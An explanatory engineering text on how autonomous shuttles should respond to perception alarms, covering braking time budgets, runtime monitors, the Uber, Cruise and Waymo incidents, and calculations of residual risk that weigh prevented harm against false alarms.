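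A remote operator may either advise the vehicle or drive it. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo's agents only advise. Both arrangements need a working connection, a free operator and a vehicle that is safe while it waits. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven US companies and found that the delay between vehicle and operator varied, and that each company apparently decides for itself how much delay is dangerous. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office doubts this, citing a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle.

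### The time budget

Developers can rule out some responses by solving the stopping-distance formula for the reaction time. If an object becomes visible at distance d, a vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a has this much time for the alarm, the decision and the build-up of braking:

t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

For a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and an object visible at 60 metres, this gives:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time left before braking must start |
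|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 6.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 24 m | 2.6 s |
| 65 km/h | 41 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 62 m | None |

At 50 km/h, the 2.6 seconds have to cover everything from the first image to full braking, including any repeated alarms the design requires. A car travelling at 80 km/h would hit the object at about 13 km/h even if the same alarm fired on the first image and the brakes acted immediately. If the alarm and the response together took one second, it would hit the object at about 50 km/h.

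At 80 km/h, a car that can see 60 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s² would have 1.3 seconds to raise the alarm and start braking, but braking that hard would also give the driver behind less time to react. The developers can instead limit the car's speed in advance. If raising the alarm and starting to brake take one second, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² must drive no faster than about 66 km/h to stop within the same 60 metres.

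A driver handover takes far longer. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the system asks the driver to take over and normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. A car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time, more than twice the distance at which the object became visible. The regulation therefore requires the system itself to react to an imminent collision. A handover is suitable for an alarm about something gradual, such as thickening fog, but is too slow for one about a person 60 metres ahead.

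A remote operator who needs 10 seconds to look at the images and decide is no faster, and the shuttle would travel 69 metres in that time. The shuttle has to brake by itself for an object in its path, and the operator can help only afterwards.

The shuttle needs 12 of its 16 metres to stop from 25 km/h, which leaves less than 0.6 seconds between the alarm and full braking. At 15 km/h, it would have 2.8 seconds. A permanent speed limit on the most difficult streets may therefore achieve more than a faster alarm.

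### The Connected Dependability Cage

Rausch and colleagues' store of tested situations is part of a safety architecture that has since gained several responses to an alarm. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for perception with two monitors, a fallback path, a remote control centre and automatic recording.

The *function monitor* checks whether several neural networks give consistent results for objects near the vehicle. It first calculates a safe zone from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores objects outside that zone. It then compares the class, distance and dimensions that each network outputs for an object. If the differences exceed thresholds from the hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag and starts a recording. A voter excludes the deviating network, and the vehicle continues with the combined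 results of the others.

The vote requires a majority of the networks to confirm each object in the zone. This rule is risky when networks miss a pedestrian. If two of three networks miss the person with the mirror and the third detects them, the third deviates from the majority, and the voter could discard the only correct result. If all three miss the person, they agree and the monitor raises no alarm. A developer who adopts the design should have the vehicle brake for an unconfirmed object in its path and accept more false alarms as a result.

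The *anomaly monitor* is a novelty alarm that scores camera images with an autoencoder or a related network. It is also meant to fire for unfamiliar behaviour, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie. When it fires, the vehicle is supposed to switch from its neural networks to a fallback that uses fixed rules. The fallback clusters lidar points and fits simple shapes to the clusters, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The vehicle can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

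If the vehicle can't resolve the problem, it alerts an operator in the remote centre, who sees the vehicle's camera images and lidar data. The operator can change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send somebody to it. Each flag also starts a recording for later development.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version, designed for a parcel van, with five driving modes: fully autonomous, limited autonomous, remote manual, manual with a driver on board, and emergency stop. Only a human safety driver can release the emergency stop. In one planned scenario, the van stops because the road narrows, and the remote driver switches it to limited autonomous mode, where it drives more slowly with a smaller safe zone. In another, leaves cover the camera, and the remote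 driver has to ask the postman to remove them.

That version had no novelty monitor. It stopped the van if lidar found an obstacle in the safe zone or if a camera image was too blurred. On a test track, the researchers drove a full-size van towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the settings until it stopped at least 1 metre short across that range. The van also drove several laps without an unnecessary stop. These are useful tests of stopping, but the researchers tuned the system on the same kind of run they reported, and they used no moving obstacles.

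The function monitor first ran on a model car in a laboratory, where Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues compared one camera network with one lidar network (*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, 2024). They tested the 2026 version in two situations, using a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park.

In the first, they attached a poster of a car to a box on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network didn't classify it as any type of vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because a vote between only two networks can't determine which one is wrong.

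In the second, a person lay on the road in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. The researchers retrained the network on the recording and repeated the test. This time the network recognised the person, and the car raised no alarm and made no emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for recognition, but the paper doesn't report whether the ordinary driving software stopped for the person still lying in front of the car. An assessor would need that result before accepting that the alarm was no longer necessary.

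The abstract refers to extensive vehicle testing, but the evaluation describes these two situations, and the researchers call it qualitative. They report no catch rate, false-alarm rate, reaction time or stopping distance. They tested each monitor separately and state that they haven't yet validated the switch to the fallback path.

The switch to the fallback path is the part of the design that most needs testing. A person lying down is not shaped like an upright cylinder, and their lidar points are close to the road surface. Aniculaesei and colleagues reported that their van's software didn't always separate the ground from relevant lidar points. The fallback path could therefore miss the person who triggered the switch. To find out, the team would have to repeat the second test with the emergency stop disabled and a dummy on the road.

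### Tempe, 2018: uncertainty without caution

The reports on the next three incidents describe no alarm labelled as a novelty alarm. In each incident, however, the software registered something uncertain or unusual, and the outcome depended on how the vehicle and its operators responded.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the software classified her:

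| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not on the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, static | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, static | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly on the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully on the car's path | Braking suppressed for 1 second |
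| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully on the car's path | Audible alert and gradual slowing |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using her previous positions to predict her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. Uncertainty about what she was therefore made the software worse at detecting that she was walking into the car's lane, when it should have made the car more cautious.

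The changing classification could have served as an alarm. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had changed its classification twice, and by the NTSB's figures the car was about 82 metres away. Braking from 72 km/h at a moderate 4 m/s², it needed 50 metres to stop, which left about 1.6 seconds for a decision. Whether such an alarm would have been practical depends on how often classifications change in harmless traffic.

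Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the suppression began, and she was looking down until about a second before the impact, while her phone streamed a television show. The software also wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision it could no longer avoid.

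Removing the suppression alone would have changed little. The software capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation with those limits gives an impact speed of about 56 km/h if braking had started 1.2 seconds before the crash, compared with the actual 63 km/h. The car had lost most of its chances to avoid the crash in the seconds before that point. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

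### San Francisco, 2023: a dangerous minimal risk condition

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi's software recognised the pedestrian only intermittently, but it detected occupied space ahead and braked because the obstacle might be a vulnerable road user. This part of the response was right in principle because it didn't depend on knowing what the object was.

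The pedestrian entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. According to the investigation, braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the software sent the braking command about half a second later. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped.

The Cruise vehicle stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Then it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side collision, so the vehicle pulled over.

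The robotaxi might have continued for up to 30 metres, but it stopped early because it registered abnormal wheel movement. It still had not recognised that someone was underneath. According to the company's investigation, this safeguard triggered an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that it slowed the vehicle gradually.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the robotaxi was already pulling over without waiting for them. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that it not move at all until the software has located every vulnerable road user, including any under the vehicle. He also notes that "minimal risk condition" means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

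The incident shows the risk of specifying "pull over" as the response to an unfamiliar input. Pulling over is safe only if the vehicle has correctly detected what is around and beneath it, and an unfamiliar input is a reason to doubt that it has. The software that chooses between responses has its own functional insufficiencies, so it needs the same analysis as the detector.

Rare failures of a response matter more as a fleet grows. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this problem could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week. At that mileage, such a collision could recur every two and a half weeks to six months in a fleet with Cruise's defect.

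Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the updated version would have kept the vehicle stationary in this incident. This is necessary evidence for the new response, but an assessor would also want tests with people in other positions and with other kinds of impact.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests at once

Waiting for a person would have prevented the dragging, but a fleet that waits can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than the agents could answer them,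 and some vehicles waited in the road.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, but that requests built up as it continued into the evening. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transport agency, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

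The emergency hotline was overloaded as well. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. A developer who plans to use the hotline as a backup for remote assistance should assume that the same event can overload both.

Each request for confirmation was cautious on its own. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That can be enough when vehicles need help at different times, but a blackout causes many of them to need it at once.

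Stationary vehicles also block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, observed this among robotaxis, which staff might have to free in a particular order. He doubts that this works well if the remote system treats each vehicle as independent.

Novelty alarms are especially likely to cause simultaneous requests for an operator, because all vehicles in a fleet usually run the same software. If a street market triggers one shuttle's alarm, it will probably trigger the next one's too. Suppose one operator supervises ten shuttles and needs two minutes for each request. On a normal day, with two requests an hour, the operator is busy for four minutes of each hour. If all ten shuttles stop at the market at the same time, the last one waits 18 minutes before the operator looks at it.

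Waymo's remedy was to send information about regional outages to the whole fleet. Wang reports that the robotaxis then don't need to contact remote assistance at each dark signal. This works because people know what a power cut is and how a car should behave in one. After a novelty alarm with an unknown cause, there may be no instruction to send. Disputes about Waymo's effect on traffic have also continued despite the improvements. KQED reports another breakdown on 4 July 2026 and a city supervisor's inquiry into it.

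### A response the shuttle's team can test

The shuttle's team has to reconcile the lessons of the two San Francisco incidents. A rule that only a person may release a stop would have kept the Cruise robotaxi still, but would leave every shuttle waiting in a blackout. The team can limit that rule to alarms where the shuttle may have hit a person. If the shuttle has hit something, or has lost track of a pedestrian close by, it should stay still until a person has checked, however long that takes. After any other alarm, it could continue at walking pace once the alarm has cleared and lidar shows a free path.

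That second rule is a compromise. Lidar may not detect a large mirror, and the team would have to show that the remaining risk at walking pace is acceptable. But without the rule, the fleet would block the street whenever something new appeared there.

The following requirements are illustrative, like the figures for the alarm itself:

| Condition | Requirement for the shuttle | Test |
|---|---|---|
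| In time | Braking reaches 2 m/s² within 0.5 s of the alarm | Track runs at 25 km/h, timed from the alarm to standstill |
| Safe without knowing what the object is | The shuttle brakes in its lane without swerving, and doesn't move again after possible contact | Dummies standing, lying and under the vehicle, with a car following and weights in place of passengers |
| Available to the whole fleet | Each shuttle can reach a safe stop without the remote link, and an operator attends to every stopped shuttle within 10 minutes | Alarms on all shuttles at once, first with the link working and then without it |
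| Verified itself | The team tests every response, including the restart, on the software version it releases | Repeat of the tests after each change to the detector, alarm, planner or brakes |

One operator who spends two minutes on each request cannot meet the ten-minute limit if more than six shuttles stop together, because the seventh waits 12 minutes. The team can hire a second operator, shorten the checks or let more shuttles continue by themselves. It should decide before the street market opens.

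Most of these tests don't need a novel object. Engineers can trigger the alarm artificially at chosen moments, first on a closed track and later in traffic with a safety driver on board, and measure how far the shuttle travels, how strongly it jolts the passengers and how closely the car behind approaches. They can also find out what a false alarm does on an empty street, at a junction and in front of a bus, which they need to know to calculate whether the alarm makes the shuttle safer.

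## Calculating the reduction in residual risk

The risk credit is the reduction in residual risk that developers claim for the alarm and the response together. It has to take into account both the injuries they prevent and those that false alarms cause. Five quantities are enough for a first estimate:

| Symbol | Meaning | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Harmful encounters per million km without the alarm | 2 |
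| d | Chance that the alarm fires in time in such an encounter | 0.6 |
| m | Chance that the response then prevents the harm | 0.5 |
| f | False alarms per million km | 1,000 |
| h | Chance that a false alarm hurts someone | 1 in 5,000 |

A harmful encounter here is one in which the shuttle would injure somebody if it had no alarm. Of the r encounters per million kilometres, the alarm fires in time in r × d, and the response prevents harm in r × d × m. That leaves r × (1 − d × m). The false alarms add f × h injuries of their own, so

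net rate of harm = r × (1 − d × m) + f × h

The example takes r = 2 from the 95% bound after a clean drive of 1.5 million kilometres. The other values are invented, with m at only 0.5 because the shuttle has so little time left after an alarm. The result is

2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) + 1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6

The alarm and response therefore cut the rate of harm by 20%. A reader who had seen a detection rate of 95% on a benchmark, and took it for the whole effect, would expect a rate of 0.1. The difference builds up as follows:

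| Assumption added | Rate of harm per million km |
|---|---|
| The alarm catches 95%, every catch prevents harm, and false alarms are harmless | 0.1 |
| The alarm catches only 60% in time | 0.8 |
| The response prevents harm in only half of those cases | 1.4 |
| One false alarm in 5,000 hurts someone | 1.6 |

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor that flags blurred or badly lit photographs of car welds before an AI model judges the welds. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It flagged 90 to 100% of those with medium or heavy disturbance, depending on the type of disturbance, and between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. The 90 to 100% can't serve as d because the laboratory scored each alarm by how disturbed the image was, regardless of whether the model had misjudged the weld.

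### When false alarms cancel the benefit

The alarm makes the shuttle safer only if r × d × m is greater than f × h. In the example, the alarm prevents 0.6 injuries per million kilometres and raises 1,000 false alarms over the same distance, so the break-even value of h is 0.6/1,000, or about 1 in 1,667. If one false alarm in 1,000 hurt someone, the net rate would be 2.4 injuries per million kilometres, which is higher than the rate without the alarm.

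The illustrative requirement for the alarm allowed one false alarm per 100 km, or 10,000 per million kilometres. If one in 5,000 false alarms hurts someone, they cause 2 injuries per million kilometres and the net rate is 3.4. That limit is far too loose for this response, so the team would have to tighten it to well under one false alarm per 333 km or choose a gentler response with a lower h.

A more sensitive threshold raises d and f together. With invented but plausible figures for three thresholds, and m and h as before:

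| Threshold | d | f per million km | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.4 | 200 | 1.64 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.60 |
| Sensitive | 0.8 | 5,000 | 2.20 |

The sensitive setting catches the largest number of harmful encounters, but it is the only one that makes the shuttle more dangerous than it was without the alarm. The strict setting is nearly as good as the medium one and raises only a fifth as many false alarms, so a team that is unsure of h should probably prefer it. Werling and colleagues describe the same trade-off at BMW, where a measure against one critical scenario can raise the risk of false reactions throughout the drive.

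The value of h depends on the response to the alarm. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines a lidar system that discards a detection if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold removes more wrong detections but also more correct ones, and each correct detection removed is a car that the motion planner doesn't know about. A false alarm here could directly cause a collision, so h may be much higher than it is for gentle braking.

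By the 3/N rule, the team needs about 5,000 harmless false alarms to show with 95% confidence that h is below break-even, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 1 in 5,000. At one false alarm per 1,000 km, that would take 5 million or 15 million kilometres of driving. The team can collect false alarms faster by triggering the alarm on purpose, provided that the traffic behind and the people on board resemble those in normal service.

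An upper bound on r is cautious for estimating the total risk, but it overstates the alarm's benefit, because an alarm has more to prevent on a more dangerous shuttle. If the true r is 0.5 instead of 2, the net rate is 0.55, and the alarm does slightly more harm than good. With the other values unchanged, the alarm reduces risk only when r exceeds 0.67. A team that claims a risk credit should therefore also calculate it for a low value of r.

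### How severity enters

So far a bruised elbow counts as much as a death. Putze and colleagues discuss an example in Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 that includes severity by splitting the tolerable rate of a harm into four factors:

A_H = R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C

R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, and P_E|HB is the chance that it occurs in a situation where it can do harm. P_C|E is the chance that nobody involved can then avoid the harm, and P_S|C is the chance that the harm reaches a given severity. Suppose the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian 200 times per million kilometres. In a tenth of these cases the shuttle is close enough to hit the pedestrian, and in a tenth of those the pedestrian can't step aside, which leaves 2 harmful encounters. If one causes serious injuries and the other minor injuries, r is 1 per million kilometres for each severity.

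The team can then apply the net-rate formula to each level. Most injuries from false alarms are probably minor, so assume that one in twenty is serious:

| Severity | Without the alarm | Left after the response | Added by false alarms | Net rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | −29% |
| Minor | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.89 | −11% |

The alarm appears more beneficial here than in the combined figure of 20%, because it mostly replaces serious injuries with minor ones. The response can also make a collision milder without preventing it. If the shuttle hits someone at 15 km/h instead of 25 km/h, a serious injury may become a minor one, which a count of injuries would not show. To account for this, the team would have to give m a higher value for serious harm and add the resulting minor injuries to the second row.

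A single weighted total would require someone to decide how many minor injuries equal one death. Putze and colleagues note that acceptance criteria can differ by severity level and propose a separate upper bound for each level, which avoids that decision.

They also criticise the Annex C.2 example on points that matter for an alarm. It considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury and developers have to add up their contributions to the risk. It also takes the last three factors from field data as though they didn't depend on the vehicle. A shuttle that often slows down for no visible reason changes how drivers behind it behave, so figures from ordinary traffic may be wrong for it.

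### Testing the alarm on conditions discovered later

The hardest quantity to estimate is d, because it should cover conditions nobody has thought of. A validation drive without harmful encounters can't be used to measure the catch rate. Staged encounters cover only known conditions, and the engineers may have tuned the alarm on those same conditions.

The team can test the alarm on triggering conditions that were unknown when it was finalised, so that nobody can have tuned it to them. On a fixed date, say 1 March, the team stores the detector and the alarm, including the alarm's model, threshold and software. It then collects the triggering conditions that engineers discover after that date from road tests, workshops, other companies' recalls or accident reports. For each condition, it stages or replays the harmful encounter with the stored versions and records whether the alarm fires before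 the latest useful moment.

Werling and colleagues similarly keep all validation data separate from development data, and they recommend restricting developers' access to it so that it can't influence the design even indirectly. A cut-off date is a stricter form of separation, because a held-out set of recordings from the same months as the training data will mostly contain the same kinds of scene.

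Suppose the team finds 20 new conditions in a year and the stored alarm catches 12 of them. The estimate of d is 0.6, but it is rough because there are so few conditions. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.39, the value of d at which an alarm would catch 12 or more of 20 conditions only 5% of the time. With d = 0.39, the net rate rises to about 1.8, so the team can support a cut of about 10% instead of 20%. If the alarm caught 60 of 100 conditions, the lower bound would be about 0.51 and the net rate about 1.7.

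The test has to meet some conditions of its own:

- The team must not select conditions because the alarm found them. If half of the 20 came from the alarm's own log, the catch rate would be too high from the start.
- Each condition must cause a harmful encounter with the stored detector, since a condition that the detector handles well gives no information about d.
- The formula needs the share of encounters that the alarm catches, so common conditions should count for more than rare ones. An alarm that catches 12 rare conditions and misses 8 common ones may have a d far below 0.6. (The bound of 0.39 treats the 20 conditions as equally common and independent.)

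Even a careful test includes only hazards that somebody eventually found. A hazard that looks ordinary in the camera images may also look ordinary to an engineer who reviews the recordings, and a novelty alarm is most likely to miss such hazards. The true d over all conditions could therefore well be lower than the measured value. The team can allow for this with an explicit assumption. If 30% of harmful encounters involve conditions still undiscovered at the end of the year, and the alarm catches none of them, then d falls from 0.39 to about 0.28 and the net rate is about 1.9.

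### When the alarm and the detector fail together

An alarm is useful only when the detector fails, so d must be estimated from cases where it does. The alarm and the detector often share a camera and training data, and sometimes part of a neural network. Kaakai and Raffi list an industrial design principle that a monitor should share no failure modes with the AI it monitors. This is difficult to achieve for a novelty alarm, as the case of the woman in the grey coat showed.

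An alarm with a 95% benchmark rate can have a d of about 0.6. Suppose 60% of harmful encounters look novel and the alarm fires in time in 95% of them. The other 40% look ordinary, and the alarm fires in 5% of those by chance. Then d = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

BMW's two-out-of-three sensor example shows how strongly a result can depend on the assumption of independence. The sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate the chance of a miss as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), so that a sensor without a miss so far doesn't count as perfect. This gives p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

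p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for the cases in which all three miss, which the first three terms count three times.

A common cause can make both sensors miss at once. If, in one encounter in 10,000, the pedestrian carries a mirror that hides them from both the camera and the lidar, the chance of a joint miss rises about tenfold, to 10⁻⁴ + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The 1,000 encounters would probably not have revealed the problem, since there is a 90% chance that none of them included such a mirror (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). To show with 95% confidence that common causes produce fewer than one joint miss in 100,000 encounters, the team would need about 300,000 encounters without such a miss, which is the scale of testing the calculation was supposed to avoid.

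Werling and colleagues call the version that assumes independent failures a first analysis. In their framework, engineers who have identified a common cause, such as rain, split the data into encounters with and without it and estimate the failure rates separately. For causes nobody has identified, engineers can use a general model of dependent failures, but Werling and colleagues concede that its parameters are hard to estimate when failures are rare.

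Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two systems that each fail with probability p and whose failures have correlation ρ:

chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

A correlation of 0 means that the failures are independent, and 1 means that the systems always fail together. If each system misses one pedestrian in 500:

| Correlation of failures | Joint misses per million encounters |
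|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.6 | About 1,200 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second system removes only 40% of the misses. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about that size between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design hardly changed it. In another experiment, networks given views of the same 3D digits from different directions made errors that were less correlated but still far from independent.

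These were simple networks, and a real camera and lidar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the figures don't transfer to a car. But they are a good reason to distrust an alarm that learned from the detector's own training images. The researchers also calculated that proving a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### A better detector can make the alarm less useful

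The catch rate also changes when the detector changes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it during training. A separate safety monitor used lidar to find obstacles and brake. Its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented, corresponds to d × m, although the monitor was not a novelty alarm. The researchers tested every version of the network with the same monitor on the same 2,400 scenarios.

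| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor, light traffic | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage, light traffic | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, light traffic | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Crashes per km without the monitor, twice as many vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage, twice as many vehicles | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, twice as many vehicles | 0.173 | 0.204 |

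The later version drove better than the earlier one without the monitor but crashed more often with it. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. Combining the new crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have underestimated the accident rate by an average of 39% across four levels of traffic.

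The simulated car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, without claiming that it is common. Because the effect is possible, the shuttle's team needs to measure d and m again each time it retrains the detector. Guerin and colleagues similarly state that their measures of a monitor's benefits and drawbacks hold only for one particular model in one operational design domain.

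### Counting the alarm's effect only once

The value of r must describe the shuttle without the alarm. If the alarm and its response were active during the 1.5 million validation kilometres, the bound of 2 is already a bound on the net rate. A team that puts it into the formula as r gets 1.6 and counts the alarm's benefit twice. A net rate of 2 corresponds to an r of (2 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 2.6.

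Other safeguards can cause the same mistake. Suppose staged tests show that the alarm prevents 30% of collisions, but the lidar safety layer is off during these tests. If the lidar layer would have prevented two thirds of the collisions that the alarm prevented, the alarm prevents only an additional 10% of collisions. The team should therefore measure r with every other safeguard switched on, and estimate d and m for the encounters that get past all of those safeguards.

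The cleanest solution is to log each moment at which the alarm would have fired during test drives, without letting it affect how the shuttle drives. A safety driver protects the people on the street, and engineers work out afterwards what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. They can then measure r without the alarm's influence. They also get a good estimate of f, since 1.5 million kilometres would contain about 1,500 false alarms, and some evidence about d if any dangerous encounters occur.

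In simulation, Terrosi and colleagues first recorded each drive without the monitor. They then replayed the drive with the monitor on and logged its alerts, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. If the monitor had been free to brake at any time, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard, making the two runs impossible to compare.

A silent alarm provides no data on m or h, because the shuttle never responds to it. The simulation had the same gap, since it left out crashes that the monitor itself might cause, although the researchers point out that hard braking often leads to rear-end collisions in road tests of autonomous vehicles. The shuttle's team therefore has to get both values from tests of the response.

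### Updating the estimate in service

Betschinske and colleagues note that monitoring under clause 13 includes checking whether the residual risk estimate made at release was accurate. Some of the inputs, such as the false alarm rate, are quick to check. At 1,000 false alarms per million kilometres, the team expects 10 in the first 10,000 km. If it counts 40, and the rate stays that high, the harm from false alarms rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the net rate to 2.2, so the alarm adds more risk than it removes. The team could discover this within weeks of release, but a wrong value of d could go unnoticed for years.

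*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for updating such estimates separately for each driving situation. Engineers divide the operational design domain by weather, time of day and similar features, and count a component's successes and failures in each combination. If the vehicle is 80% sure that it is in rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. The method then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall estimate, and tracks how uncertain each part is.

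They tried it on a detector's results for 24,650 people in labelled dashcam images:

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog. The 25% estimate comes from the formula Werling and colleagues used for their sensors, (5 + 1)/(22 + 2). The pooled figure of 65% looks precise because it is based on so many people, but it doesn't show how poorly the detector did in fog. The new method gave the same average with about 21 times as much uncertainty. A team could apply this method to the alarm's catch rate, d, and restrict the service, or test more, wherever d is low or poorly known.

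Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It gives a missed pedestrian close to the vehicle the same weight as one far away. It never discounts old data, so past successes can keep the estimate favourable after a detector has become worse. It also can't account for situations that nobody has met or thought of. A person behind a mirror would be recorded as one miss among thousands in "clear, daytime", and the estimate would hardly change. The experiment also used labels that show where the people were. A shuttle in service has no labels, so reviewers or another sensor must find the misses first.

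Conservative Bayesian inference methods start from a few beliefs that an assessor is willing to state and calculate the most cautious conclusion that fits them and the driving record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to a vehicle that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive the same roads in spring and summer. The assessor states how confident they are that failures will be no more likely in the new season, and the method calculates how much of the earlier evidence still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work that carries evidence across a software update, assuming the update is an improvement. Because the simulated car crashed more often with a better driver, an assessor should ask whether that assumption covers the whole vehicle,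 including its monitor.

### Are these numbers false precision?

Some engineers will object to the whole calculation. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, let alone sample from them, so a value such as d = 0.6 is partly a guess, and writing "1.6 per million kilometres" makes it look more reliable than it is. Putze and colleagues found that the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test planning don't require quantifying risk, and that a purely qualitative evaluation is permissible.

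The objection is right about single figures. But an engineer who writes "the alarm reduces the risk" is already claiming that r × d × m is greater than f × h, and leaving out the numbers makes that claim harder to check. As Putze and colleagues point out, a team with a numerical acceptance criterion also needs a numerical estimate of the residual risk. If the team considers d unknowable, it can set d to zero and claim no credit for the alarm, but it still has to count the false alarms, which raise the rate from 2 to 2.2.

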